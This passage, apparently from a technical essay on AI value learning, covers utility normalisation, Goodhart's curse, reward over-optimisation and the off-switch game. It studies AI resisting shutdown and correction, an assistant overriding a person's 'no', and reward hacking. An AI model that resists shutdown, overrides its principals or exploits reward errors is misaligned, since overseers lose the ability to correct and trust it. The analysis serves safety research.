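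MacAskill and colleagues object that rescaling utility functions to equalize the gap between the best option and the average treats mirror images differently. Suppose one function has nine options at 0 and one at −10, and another has nine at 0 and one at +10. The best option is 1 point above the average in the first and 9 points above it in the second, so after rescaling, the first function counts nine times as much as the second. It is hard to see why an assistant should give a person's possible fears that much more weight than her possible hopes, or why it should do so through a rescaling rule.

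Scaling candidates by their range treats mirror images alike but ignores everything between the extremes. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Sophie gives 99% credence to a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to a view on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. If both theories are scaled to the same range, the lie is as bad on the absolutist view as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one, so even 1% credence is enough to forbid it. An assistant could likewise give too much weight to a candidate on which Alice cares only whether a flight takes her dog. That candidate puts every flight at one end of its range or the other, while one based on price and time puts most flights in the middle.

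MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to equalise variance. In one argument, they treat a theory's values for the available options as the coordinates of a point. A theory that values every option equally has no influence on the decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest such theory. For a given number of options, the straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so giving theories equal influence means giving them equal variance. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, and that a different measure leads to equalising range instead. A separate argument, based on how much each theory would gain from a little more credence, also favours variance.

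But variance depends on how the designer counts the options. In the two-candidate example, suppose the assistant can make the 90 paperclips in red or blue, and the person doesn't care about the colour. Listing the two colours separately leaves the ranges unchanged, but it changes the standard deviations enough to switch the choice from 50 of each to 90 paperclips. Armstrong considers this sensitivity a big worry, because it means nobody can simply leave irrelevant details out of the calculation. The designer could solve this case by giving each colour half the weight of an ordinary option, but must then decide how much weight to give every option.

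An option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the assistant can make nothing, which is about the most ordinary option it has and is worth 0 under both candidates. Range, standard deviation and best minus average then all switch to 90 paperclips. Dividing by the best achievable value isn't affected, because it ignores every option except the best. Armstrong reports that, of the methods he compared, range satisfies the most formal conditions, but that he and his collaborators found no method clearly better in every way.

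### Which options should count

The designer also has to decide whether to rescale for each decision separately or once across all the decisions the assistant might face. Rescaling each time is easier, but it gives the same weight to a candidate under which the current choice hardly matters as to one under which it matters enormously. MacAskill and colleagues show that it can also lead to cycles, where the same person should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

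They prefer to rescale across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each was before she learned anything. They accept that this is hard to apply because they are trying to say which choices are right, not to provide a procedure. But an assistant would have to apply it, so it would need some estimate of every flight Alice might ever consider before it could compare the four on offer.

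Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, adapt variance for an agent that makes many decisions in sequence. Their agent chooses the action that maximises

Σ C_i · (Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)) ÷ √(σ_i² + ε)

C_i is the credence in theory i, Q_i is the value of the action according to that theory, and μ_i is the average of Q_i over the available actions. The variance σ_i² is averaged over the situations the agent encounters, so some decisions can still matter more than others under a given theory. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a theory assigns equal value to all available actions in every situation.

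They also tried giving each theory a budget of votes to cast over time, which avoids choosing a scale. But a theory can use its whole budget on a slight preference. Also, an option that no theory ranks first can't win, which would rule out the mixed batch for someone whose θ is either 0.1 or 0.9, even though that batch is the obvious compromise.

Another approach is to give one good the same value under every theory. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests using the dollar. For Alice's four flights, at 50–50, this switches the booking from the $2 flight to the $9 one. Fixing the value of an hour instead switches it to the $1 flight. The commenter recognizes the danger for theories that place little value on dollars and suggests using a broad basket of resources. The commenter ultimately thinks the approach is sane for learning a person's values, though not for moral uncertainty. It seems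 reasonable to me for a travel assistant too, but only because money is already the usual measure there, and the flights show that a different measure can change the booking.

### Choosing the prior and the scale together

The designer might reply that a candidate's scale is not a separate choice from its probability. The two enter the average only as a product, so multiplying a candidate's utilities by 10 has the same effect on decisions as making that candidate 10 times as probable relative to the others.

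In the office-supply game, dividing every reward by (1 − θ) made the assistant switch to paperclips. The designer can undo this by choosing a prior proportional to (1 − θ). The mixed batch is then worth 100 on average and 90 of either item are worth 90, so the assistant makes the mixed batch again. The correction still holds after later evidence, as long as the behaviour model gives the same predictions as before, because Bayes' rule then changes the product of a candidate's probability and its reward scale by the same factor as the probability. The assistant needs only this product, one weight per candidate, to make decisions.

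Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves a related result about two people who build a machine together. If no other policy would be better for both of them, the machine's policy maximizes some weighted sum of their expected utilities. The weights work like the probabilities of a coin toss that decides whose view of the world is true. As observations come in, the weights shift towards the person whose beliefs better predicted them. Critch points out that this resembles Bayes' rule algebraically but means something quite different, since the weights set how much priority each person gets. The two people can bargain over the starting weights, but when the weights are on candidates for what Alice wants, the designer has to set them.

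I think the reply is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't specify what the weights should be. Data showing that 20% of people want the wide block shape would give a designer a probability but not a scale. Adjusting the prior to compensate for a scale also means that it no longer represents what the designer believes. In the office-supply game, the adjusted prior gives a 70% chance that the person prefers staples, when the designer thinks the chance is 50%. An assistant that used the 70% figure to predict her next action, or to tell her how sure it was, would be wrong. It needs unadjusted probabilities to make predictions and a separate set of weights to make decisions.

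The choice of scale matters beyond the office supplies example. Rules that protect the person against the worst candidate also need a common scale, because they compare values across candidates. If an assistant can influence which preferences it ends up serving, the scale can determine which ones it steers towards. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), for example, one possible career gives a robot 10 points and the other gives it 1.

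### Units in stated and inferred wishes

The weight λ that Shah and colleagues put on an instruction raises the same units problem, because it has to convert points for following the instruction into the points the robot inferred from the room.

Suppose the robot assumes β = 1 and infers that Alice would lose 5 points if it broke her vase. The short route through the vase scores 2 points more on the instruction than going round. Setting λ = 2 doubles that advantage to 4 points, which is less than the 5-point loss, so the robot goes round. If the robot had assumed β = 2, the same evidence would have fitted a loss of 2.5 points just as well, and the robot would have walked through the vase, even though Alice's preferences, her instruction and the room were the same. A λ tuned for one inference method may therefore be badly wrong for another.

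Normalising both terms would make λ easier to interpret, but the designer would still have to choose a normalisation method and a value for λ. *MORAL* takes a more promising approach by learning the weights on its reward functions from people's preferences between outcomes. Scale still matters there. If the rewards are very large, the system treats a single answer as nearly conclusive and may discard most of the possible weights, so the method rescales the rewards first.

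Asking Alice works better here than it does for the average over candidates. She has both wishes at once, so she can say how long a detour she would accept to save the vase, and the designer can set λ to match. For the average, she would have to compare how many points a paperclip would be worth to her if she liked paperclips nine times as much as staples with how many a staple would be worth if her preferences were reversed, and she can't do that.

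## Maximising an estimate that may be wrong

Once an assistant has averaged over its candidates, it picks the option with the highest average. This favours options that the assistant has overrated. Even if each estimate was as likely to be too high as too low before the choice, the highest one is probably too high.

Suppose an assistant rates hotels for Alice that would all suit her equally well, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-rated hotel is then the one with the largest upward error. That error averages 0.85 points with 3 hotels, 1.54 with 10, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

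*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that this can happen even when the hotels aren't equal. The hotel the assistant chose is rated at least as high as the one that would suit Alice best, and its true value is no higher, so its error (rating minus true value) is at least as large. The best hotel's error averages zero, so the chosen hotel's error averages at least zero. It averages exactly zero only if the assistant is certain to pick the best hotel.

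The average disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that, with three options, it is 0.85 when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

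A choice can turn out worse than estimated and still be the best one available. If all the ratings are equally noisy, the top-rated hotel is still Alice's best bet, but she should expect it to be worse than its rating suggests. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* makes this point against people who think the curse leaves optimisers worse off than everyone else.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value works badly when some estimates are much noisier than others. In an example from the essay *Goodhart's Curse*, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the losing actions about nine times in ten.

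### Goodhart's curse

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky combined it with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. In his version, designers give an AI a utility function U that stands in for people's real values V. Even if U is right on average, the outcomes with the highest U tend to be ones where U exceeds V. An AI that maximises U thus tends to choose outcomes where its designers made their biggest mistakes. A more capable AI considers more options and so reaches errors that a weaker one would miss, just as the error was larger with 1,000 hotels than with 10.

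Unlike the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, this one can occur even if the proxy omits nothing.

### What a correct prior does

An assistant doesn't have to take its estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value, combine it with a prior using Bayes' rule, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. Suppose the true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, the errors have standard deviation σ, and both follow normal distributions. Then

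corrected estimate = m + [ τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²) ] × (estimate − m)

The fraction in brackets is never more than 1, so the correction shrinks each estimate towards m, and shrinks noisier estimates more. When the hotels are all equally good, τ is 0 and every rating shrinks to m.

Suppose instead that 100 hotels actually differ in worth, with m = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1. The top rating averages 3.55, but the hotel that received it is worth 1.77 on average. The fraction is 1/2, so the corrected estimate also averages 1.77 and the expected disappointment is zero.

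The same holds for any correct prior, normal or not. An option's posterior mean is by definition the average of its true value given the ratings. The assistant chooses using only the ratings, so the option it picks is worth, on average, what the assistant expects.

Shrinking can also improve the choice. Suppose one hotel has a rating of 2 with an error of 0.5, and another has a rating of 3 with an error of 2. With the same prior, the corrected estimates are 1.6 and 0.6, so the assistant should book the first.

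An assistant in an assistance game makes this correction automatically, because it maximises an average over its belief. In the office-supply game, the assistant expected 90 staples to be worth 75, which is exactly their average worth across all the people who would have made two staples first.

### When the prior is wrong

If the designer's prior is wrong, the disappointment returns. Suppose the designer thinks the hotels' quality has a standard deviation of 2, but the true figure is 1. The assistant then multiplies each rating by 4/5 instead of 1/2. With 100 hotels, the one it picks has an average estimated value of 2.84 points but an average true value of 1.77. With 1,000 hotels, the gap grows to 1.38.

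The assistant still books the right hotel in that case, because it has shrunk every rating by the same fraction. A mistake about the size of the errors can do more damage. Suppose the assistant also considers 100 holiday flats, which vary in quality as much as the hotels do. It assumes its ratings of the flats are as reliable as its ratings of the hotels, but the errors in the flat ratings have a standard deviation of 5. The best-rated flat gets an average rating of 12.8, which the assistant corrects to 6.4. It should have multiplied the rating by 1/26, which gives 0.5. The assistant will almost always book a flat worth about 0.5 when it could have booked a hotel worth 1.77.

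An AI that searches widely is especially likely to make this kind of mistake. *AISC team report*, which discusses ways to limit optimisation, notes that the best actions usually lie outside the range where designers have much data about true value. For those actions, the AI has to rely on its prior about how trustworthy the proxy is.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents Smith and Winkler's correction as the solution. Abram Demski once made a similar claim, but he changes his mind in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* He points out that averaging several slightly wrong utility functions produces another slightly wrong one, which may fail under enough optimisation as each of them would.

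Including the right function among the candidates is not enough either. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 100, and the true one has a probability of 40%. An outcome that scores 0 under the true candidate and 100 under all the others averages 60, so it beats an outcome that scores 100 under the true candidate and 0 under the others, which averages 40. In the worst case, the true candidate needs a probability above one half to be sure of any influence. Demski expects real cases to be less extreme, because candidates that all explain the same evidence should agree about a lot. A reply beneath his essay adds that the loss will be limited if the true function drops steeply whenever something important runs out. For this to work, the assistant would need to represent that drop on the right scale.

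### Errors with heavy tails

According to *Goodhart's Curse*, nobody had yet worked out exactly when the curse applies. If a proxy and the true value are positively correlated and jointly normal, for example, choosing the highest proxy is still the best way to get a high true value. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that much depends on how often very large errors occur. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

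Suppose the quality of answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error. The next table compares two distributions for the error. One is normal, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the other is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed distribution.

| Score | Average quality with normal error | Average quality with heavy-tailed error |
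|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With the normal error, a score of 20 most likely combines high quality with a large positive error. With the heavy-tailed error, quality of 10 is far rarer than an error of 20, so nearly all of the score is error. An assistant that knew the error was heavy-tailed would prefer the answer scoring 5 to the one scoring 20. If it assumed normal errors, it would choose the answer scoring 20 and expect a quality of 10.

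Developers usually try to limit such failures by keeping the trained system close to the one they started with, subtracting from its score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the scores are heavy-tailed, because for any average score there is then a policy that reaches it with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

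For example, suppose one answer in a billion gets a score of a million by mistake. If the trained system gives such answers one time in 100,000, its average score rises by 10 points, while the divergence stays below 0.0001. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality rises without limit as the penalty is relaxed.

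Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, systems that learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers, and found scores consistent with light tails. For one model, they searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points at a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the researchers think the independence assumption probably fails in practice and that future reward sources may have heavier tails.

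### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers can measure the damage directly if they have a stand-in for the true reward. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy models on its judgements. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

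According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), methods that train directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way when they move too far from the starting system. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in one comparison, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion when trained directly on preferences. It also notes that over-optimisation depended only weakly on the size of the language model being trained, although researchers had tested just two sizes.

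Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data to this picture. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the original system obeys

gain ≤ σ × √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

K is the KL divergence the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain even when the quality of every answer is known perfectly. For example, picking the best of 100 answers with that knowledge gains 2.51 standard deviations at a divergence of 3.6, where the limit is 2.69. The second term limits the gain no matter how far the system moves from its starting point.

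Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted divergence should grow only with the logarithm of pM. Beyond that, the designer risks over-optimising the proxy. Extra data therefore helps little. If p is 1/1,000, the largest gain allowed is 3.58 standard deviations with 300,000 comparisons and 4.17 with 3 million.

The test of the law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The law fitted well, with an R² of 97% to 99%, and better than laws in which the gain grows in proportion to the data or to its square root. These proxies are small by current standards, and the gold judgements again came from a model, which may make them easier for another model to learn than a person's.

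Outside such experiments, nobody has a gold score to show when to stop optimising. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, without a mathematical description of the errors in an objective, a designer cannot tell harmless errors from those that lead to failure under strong optimisation.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

An assistant can be more careful about how it reads an objective in the first place. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, the assistant treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants. It assumes that she chose one that works well in the situations she had in mind:

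P(written reward | θ) is proportional to exp( β × the value under θ of what that reward leads to in those situations )

Suppose Alice writes a rule for scoring flights that subtracts 1 point per dollar and 9 per hour in the air, and she considers only direct flights when writing it. The assistant later finds a flight with an overnight stop that scores 5 points higher than the best alternative. If it took her rule literally, it would book that flight. Under inverse reward design, the assistant recognises that the rule is no evidence about whether she hates overnight stops or enjoys an evening in a new city, because it would have served her equally well on direct flights either way.

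Recognising this isn't enough to change the booking. If the stop is equally likely to be worth −20 or +20 to her, it is worth 0 on average, and the flight is still 5 points ahead. The assistant also has to be cautious. A worst-case planner counts the stop as −20, which puts the flight 15 points behind, so it books the alternative. The assistant could also ask her.

This caution makes the assistant miss good outcomes as well as avoid bad ones. If Alice would have loved the evening, the worst-case planner has lost her 25 points. A milder rule subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from each average, but the designer must choose the multiple. *Goodhart's Curse* warns that an AI cautious enough never to underestimate the danger might never act at all, or might frustrate its programmers so much that they switch the caution off in cases that seem safe.

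Risk aversion also depends on the assistant being more uncertain about the ratings that are more likely to be wrong. The assistant that overrated the holiday flats thought its ratings of flats and hotels were equally reliable, so it would have subtracted the same amount from every option's rating and booked the same flat.

More learning can even remove the protection. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a hypothetical example in which designers use a precise but mistaken definition of human values, based on what human brains want. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what the definition implies, so it listens when people object. Later it scans a brain and works out that, under the definition, people want heroin above all. It is now certain, so it no longer learns anything about its target from someone shouting "stop".

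### Limiting how far the assistant optimises

Keeping the assistant close to a trusted policy doesn't require identifying where its estimates are wrong. However, it prevents the assistant from improving much on that policy, and the heavy-tailed example shows that even a small KL divergence can still allow a lot of exploitation of those errors.

Quantilisation, proposed by Jessica Taylor, sets a stricter limit. The assistant considers what a trusted policy might do, ranks those actions by estimated utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, no action is more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. In the example, the assistant would give the one-in-a-billion answer with the mistaken score of a million at most once in 10 million responses. This would add at most 0.1 points to its average score, instead of 10.

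If a human travel agent would make a disastrous booking once in a million times, an assistant that quantilises her choices at 1% does so at most once in 10,000. That may be acceptable for one trip, but not for a service that makes 10,000 bookings a day, which could average one disaster a day. Quantilisation also gives up some benefit. If the estimates are accurate and the options' values are normally distributed, a random pick from the top 1% is on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000 options. Quantilisation also needs a trusted policy that rarely does serious harm, which may not exist for tasks that nobody has done before.

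Demski finds quantilisation appealing because a designer who is surer of the utility function can safely let the assistant optimise harder. He doubts that representing uncertainty explicitly makes it safe for an assistant to optimise without limit. *Goodhart's Curse* also favours milder optimisation, but warns that an AI may exploit any loophole in the definition of "mild".

### Discounting uncertain rewards

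Another approach lowers the value of an action when the evidence about it conflicts. Developers can train several reward models and see where they disagree, a method that the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines this with disagreement between the people who supply the rewards:

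score = μ ÷ ( 1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h) )

Here μ is the average estimated value of an action, σ_m is the disagreement among the system's own estimates, and σ_h is the disagreement among annotators. The weights λ, α and β set how strongly disagreement counts. This β is unrelated to the one in the Boltzmann formula. With λ = 2 and the other weights at 0.5, an action with an estimated value of 8, σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 3 scores 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6. An action with an estimated value of 4 and no disagreement scores higher, at 4.

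Singha tested the method in grids containing traps that looked rewarding but were harmful. In the largest grid, the agent visited the traps 274 times in its last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 for a standard learning algorithm. On a smaller grid, its true return was still negative, at −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard algorithm.

The test favoured the method because one of the three simulated annotators gave highly variable rewards to the traps, which made them stand out. Singha assumes that errors in the reward are larger where disagreement is larger. If every annotator overlooks the same problem and every estimate repeats the mistake, the method discounts nothing.

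The formula also works badly when values are negative. An action with an estimated value of −8 and the same disagreements scores −1.6, so it ranks above an action that everyone agrees is worth −4. Division shrinks uncertain losses as well as uncertain gains, and shrinking a loss makes a risky action look better. To avoid this, the designer would have to choose a zero point low enough to keep every value positive, and that choice would affect which actions rank highest.

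### Preserving people's power to choose

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid estimating what a person currently wants. Their robot considers a wide range of goals that she might have and tries to keep as many as possible within her reach. It measures her power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where V(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she pursued it, given her limited knowledge and rationality, and the sum runs over all the possible goals. If she can choose between two destinations and be sure of reaching either, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1 so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, four destinations that she would each reach half the time give her log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits.

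When its actions affect several people, the robot combines their power in a way that gives the most weight to losses by people who have little. With Heitzig and Potham's settings, the robot can't make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options by giving more power to others who already have at least that much. They expect the objective to encourage the robot to share information, follow orders and avoid irreversible changes.

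Maximising human power protects a person from a robot's wrong guess about her goals, but the robot can still be wrong about how the world works or how well she makes decisions. Its measure of power is also a proxy, and Heitzig and Potham have the robot maximise it only softly, so that it is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. They conclude that this objective might be safer than maximising utility directly.

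The measure treats every goal on the list alike, so it gives the robot no reason to favour the goals a person actually has. If Alice's sister is getting married in Lisbon on Saturday, the robot might keep enough money in her account for a ticket, but it wouldn't book the flight until she asked.

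## When the assistant defers to the person

If an assistant isn't sure whether Alice wants the ticket to Lisbon, it can propose the booking and let her accept or reject it. Whether it asks depends on what it expects to gain from her answer. Whether the assistant would let Alice switch it off depends on the same calculation.

Most objectives give a machine some reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His three theorems suggest that machines meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to sacrifice something they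 value to do so. A machine that is uncertain about what the person wants might have different incentives, because her decision to switch it off would be evidence of what she wants.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this idea in a game with one robot, one person and one possible action. The action is worth U to the person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

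- It can act at once and bypass her, which is worth E[U], the average of U over its belief.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting for her is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)].

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she stops the action whenever it would hurt her.

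The larger of U and 0 is at least as large as either of them, so waiting for a rational person is always at least as good as the alternatives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is 99% sure that the action is good. They compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

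The result depends on the person pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning struck the switch half the time, waiting would be worth 1, half the value of acting, so the robot would have a reason to shield the switch from lightning, but not from her.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability ε. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε. Waiting is at least as good as acting only if ε is at most 0.4. This limit falls as the robot becomes more confident.

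| | 60% sure the action is good | 95% sure the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at once | 2 | 9 |
| Waiting for someone who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Waiting for someone who errs with probability ε | 6 − 10ε | 9.5 − 10ε |
| Highest ε at which waiting is worthwhile | 40% | 5% |

In both columns the limit equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, so it defers only to someone who errs no more often than it does. This holds because the possible gain and loss are the same size. If a bad action lost her 100 points instead of 10, a robot that was 95% sure its action was good would expect 4.5 points from acting and would defer to anyone who erred less than about 34% of the time.

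An assistant can sensibly refuse to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has the right destination and the toddler couldn't judge whether it was driving badly.

Adults are less likely to make a mistake when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also use a Boltzmann model with two options, in which the chance that she allows the action is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βU)). If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

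advantage of waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how steeply her chance of allowing the action rises with U, on average over the belief, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choice depends on U, and the second is what it would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. With μ = 2 and β = 1, acting is better by about 0.2 points if σ is 1, but waiting is better by about 0.3 if σ is 3.

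A designer might therefore want to make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but this can make the robot less useful. Suppose a person errs 20% of the time and the action has a 95% chance of being good. A robot that knows this acts and averages 9 points, while one that wrongly believes the chance is 60% waits and averages 7.5. Too much certainty also loses points. If the true chance is 60% and the robot believes it is 95%, it acts and averages 2 points, when waiting would have averaged 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

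### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) rejects three assumptions behind the original result: that the assistant maximises expected utility, that it is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and that it has perfect access to the person's preferences.

An assistant that doesn't maximize expected utility may avoid learning. Some decision rules give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an assistant that follows one may avoid asking because the answer could mislead it. A designer might choose such a rule to make the assistant cautious, as with the worst-case planner that avoided the overnight stop, but the rule could also make the assistant less likely to ask.

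Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so real assistants will at best approximate it. Neth argues that an advanced assistant will also realise that its updating might go wrong. However small the probability it assigns to such an error, there is some situation in which maximising expected utility requires it to turn down free information.

Imperfect access to the person's preferences is probably the most common problem. A microphone can garble a spoken "yes", and people sometimes lie about what they want or deceive themselves. Neth illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. In Russell's original version, the assistant thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Neth adds a version with a range of −10 to 90.

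| Range of possible values | Booking at once | Asking, if her answer is always right | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Asking gains only half a point in the second version, so a small chance of a wrong answer cancels it.

An assistant can also want the information without wanting to obey. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time. In the second version, booking at once is worth 40 points and following her answer is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then deciding is also worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. If she says no, the assistant still estimates the hotel's average value at almost 3 points, because it was so confident beforehand that a mistake is a plausible explanation. The theorem about free information still holds, but it guarantees only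 that the assistant is willing to hear her answer, not that it will follow it.

Neth accepts that the assistant is right to book if its prior is reasonable, but points out that researchers turned to uncertain objectives because they couldn't write down a correct reward function, and a correct prior over reward functions may be just as hard to write down. With a bad prior, the same reasoning could go badly wrong. In another example from Russell, an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubts that their answer would reflect what they really want, it may go ahead without asking.

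### Fully updated deference

The table above simply assumed that confidence rose from 60% to 95%, but an assistant normally becomes more confident as it learns. Suppose Alice errs 10% of the time. At 60% confidence, her assistant waits for her, because waiting is worth 5 points and acting is worth 2. At 95%, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9, so it stops waiting. An assistant that defers because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned as much as it expects to. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference.

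Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. This rules out blue paperclips and leaves red paperclips and yellow staples at 50% each. If the AI picks one, it can expect half of the best possible result. If people left to themselves would achieve 60% of that result, the AI can expect to do better by letting the programmer switch it off than by guessing.

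But the AI could also stay on, find out what people want and then produce it. If it expects to succeed, this option is worth close to 100%, so it resists the shutdown. It may resist long before it has finished learning, because it expects to know more later. The original game ruled this option out by making the person's decision the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

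The person is at risk if the AI's final estimate of their preferences is wrong. Suppose people want neither paperclips nor staples. The AI asks which colour they prefer, hears "red", and fills the universe with red paperclips. Its uncertainty gave it a reason to ask questions, but only ones that distinguish between the preferences it already considered possible.

One response is that an assistant shouldn't always obey a person if it has the right candidates for what she wants and the right model of her behaviour. Good parents don't do everything an angry toddler demands, and a self-driving car shouldn't stop in traffic because a toddler pressed the off switch. If the assistant has correctly learned what the person wants, its refusal serves her. It would also have good reason to learn for a long time before doing anything irreversible, since a delay usually does little harm compared with a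 permanent mistake.

Russell makes a similar reply in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten reports. He argues that an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better candidate a probability of zero. If its final estimate were only 0.1% off, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. He adds that staying on to observe is also an action, so unless the AI is sure that people would allow it, it should propose this too and let them decide.

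Yudkowsky answers that the AI doesn't need to be certain to stop learning. It stops when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and then it maximises the average over the remaining candidates. He expects that average to be far from what people value under any rule for learning preferences that anyone currently knows how to write. People would need to switch the AI off only if its rule were flawed, and in that case it would resist when its designers tried to correct the flaw.

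Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two men disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people's preferences that nobody can correct. This happens easily in a game with two or three candidates, and a robot with the wrong discount factor can draw the wrong conclusion even from unlimited data. Neither case shows how large the error would be in an assistant with a very broad set of candidates. Russell's 99.9% applies to an error of 0.1% in the utility itself. A small error in the behaviour model or the list of candidates could produce a much larger error in the utility, as when the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem drives an omitted attribute to its minimum.

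### When a refusal looks like a mistake

The case for overriding a person depends on the assistant being able to tell her mistakes from its own. Neth cites Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) among work showing that errors in the assistant's model can also make the assistant stop deferring.

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that a flight is worth +10 to Alice, thinks that it is otherwise worth −10, and believes that she answers wrongly 10% of the time. She rejects the flight. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the flight is good is now

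0.95 × 0.1 ÷ (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 68%

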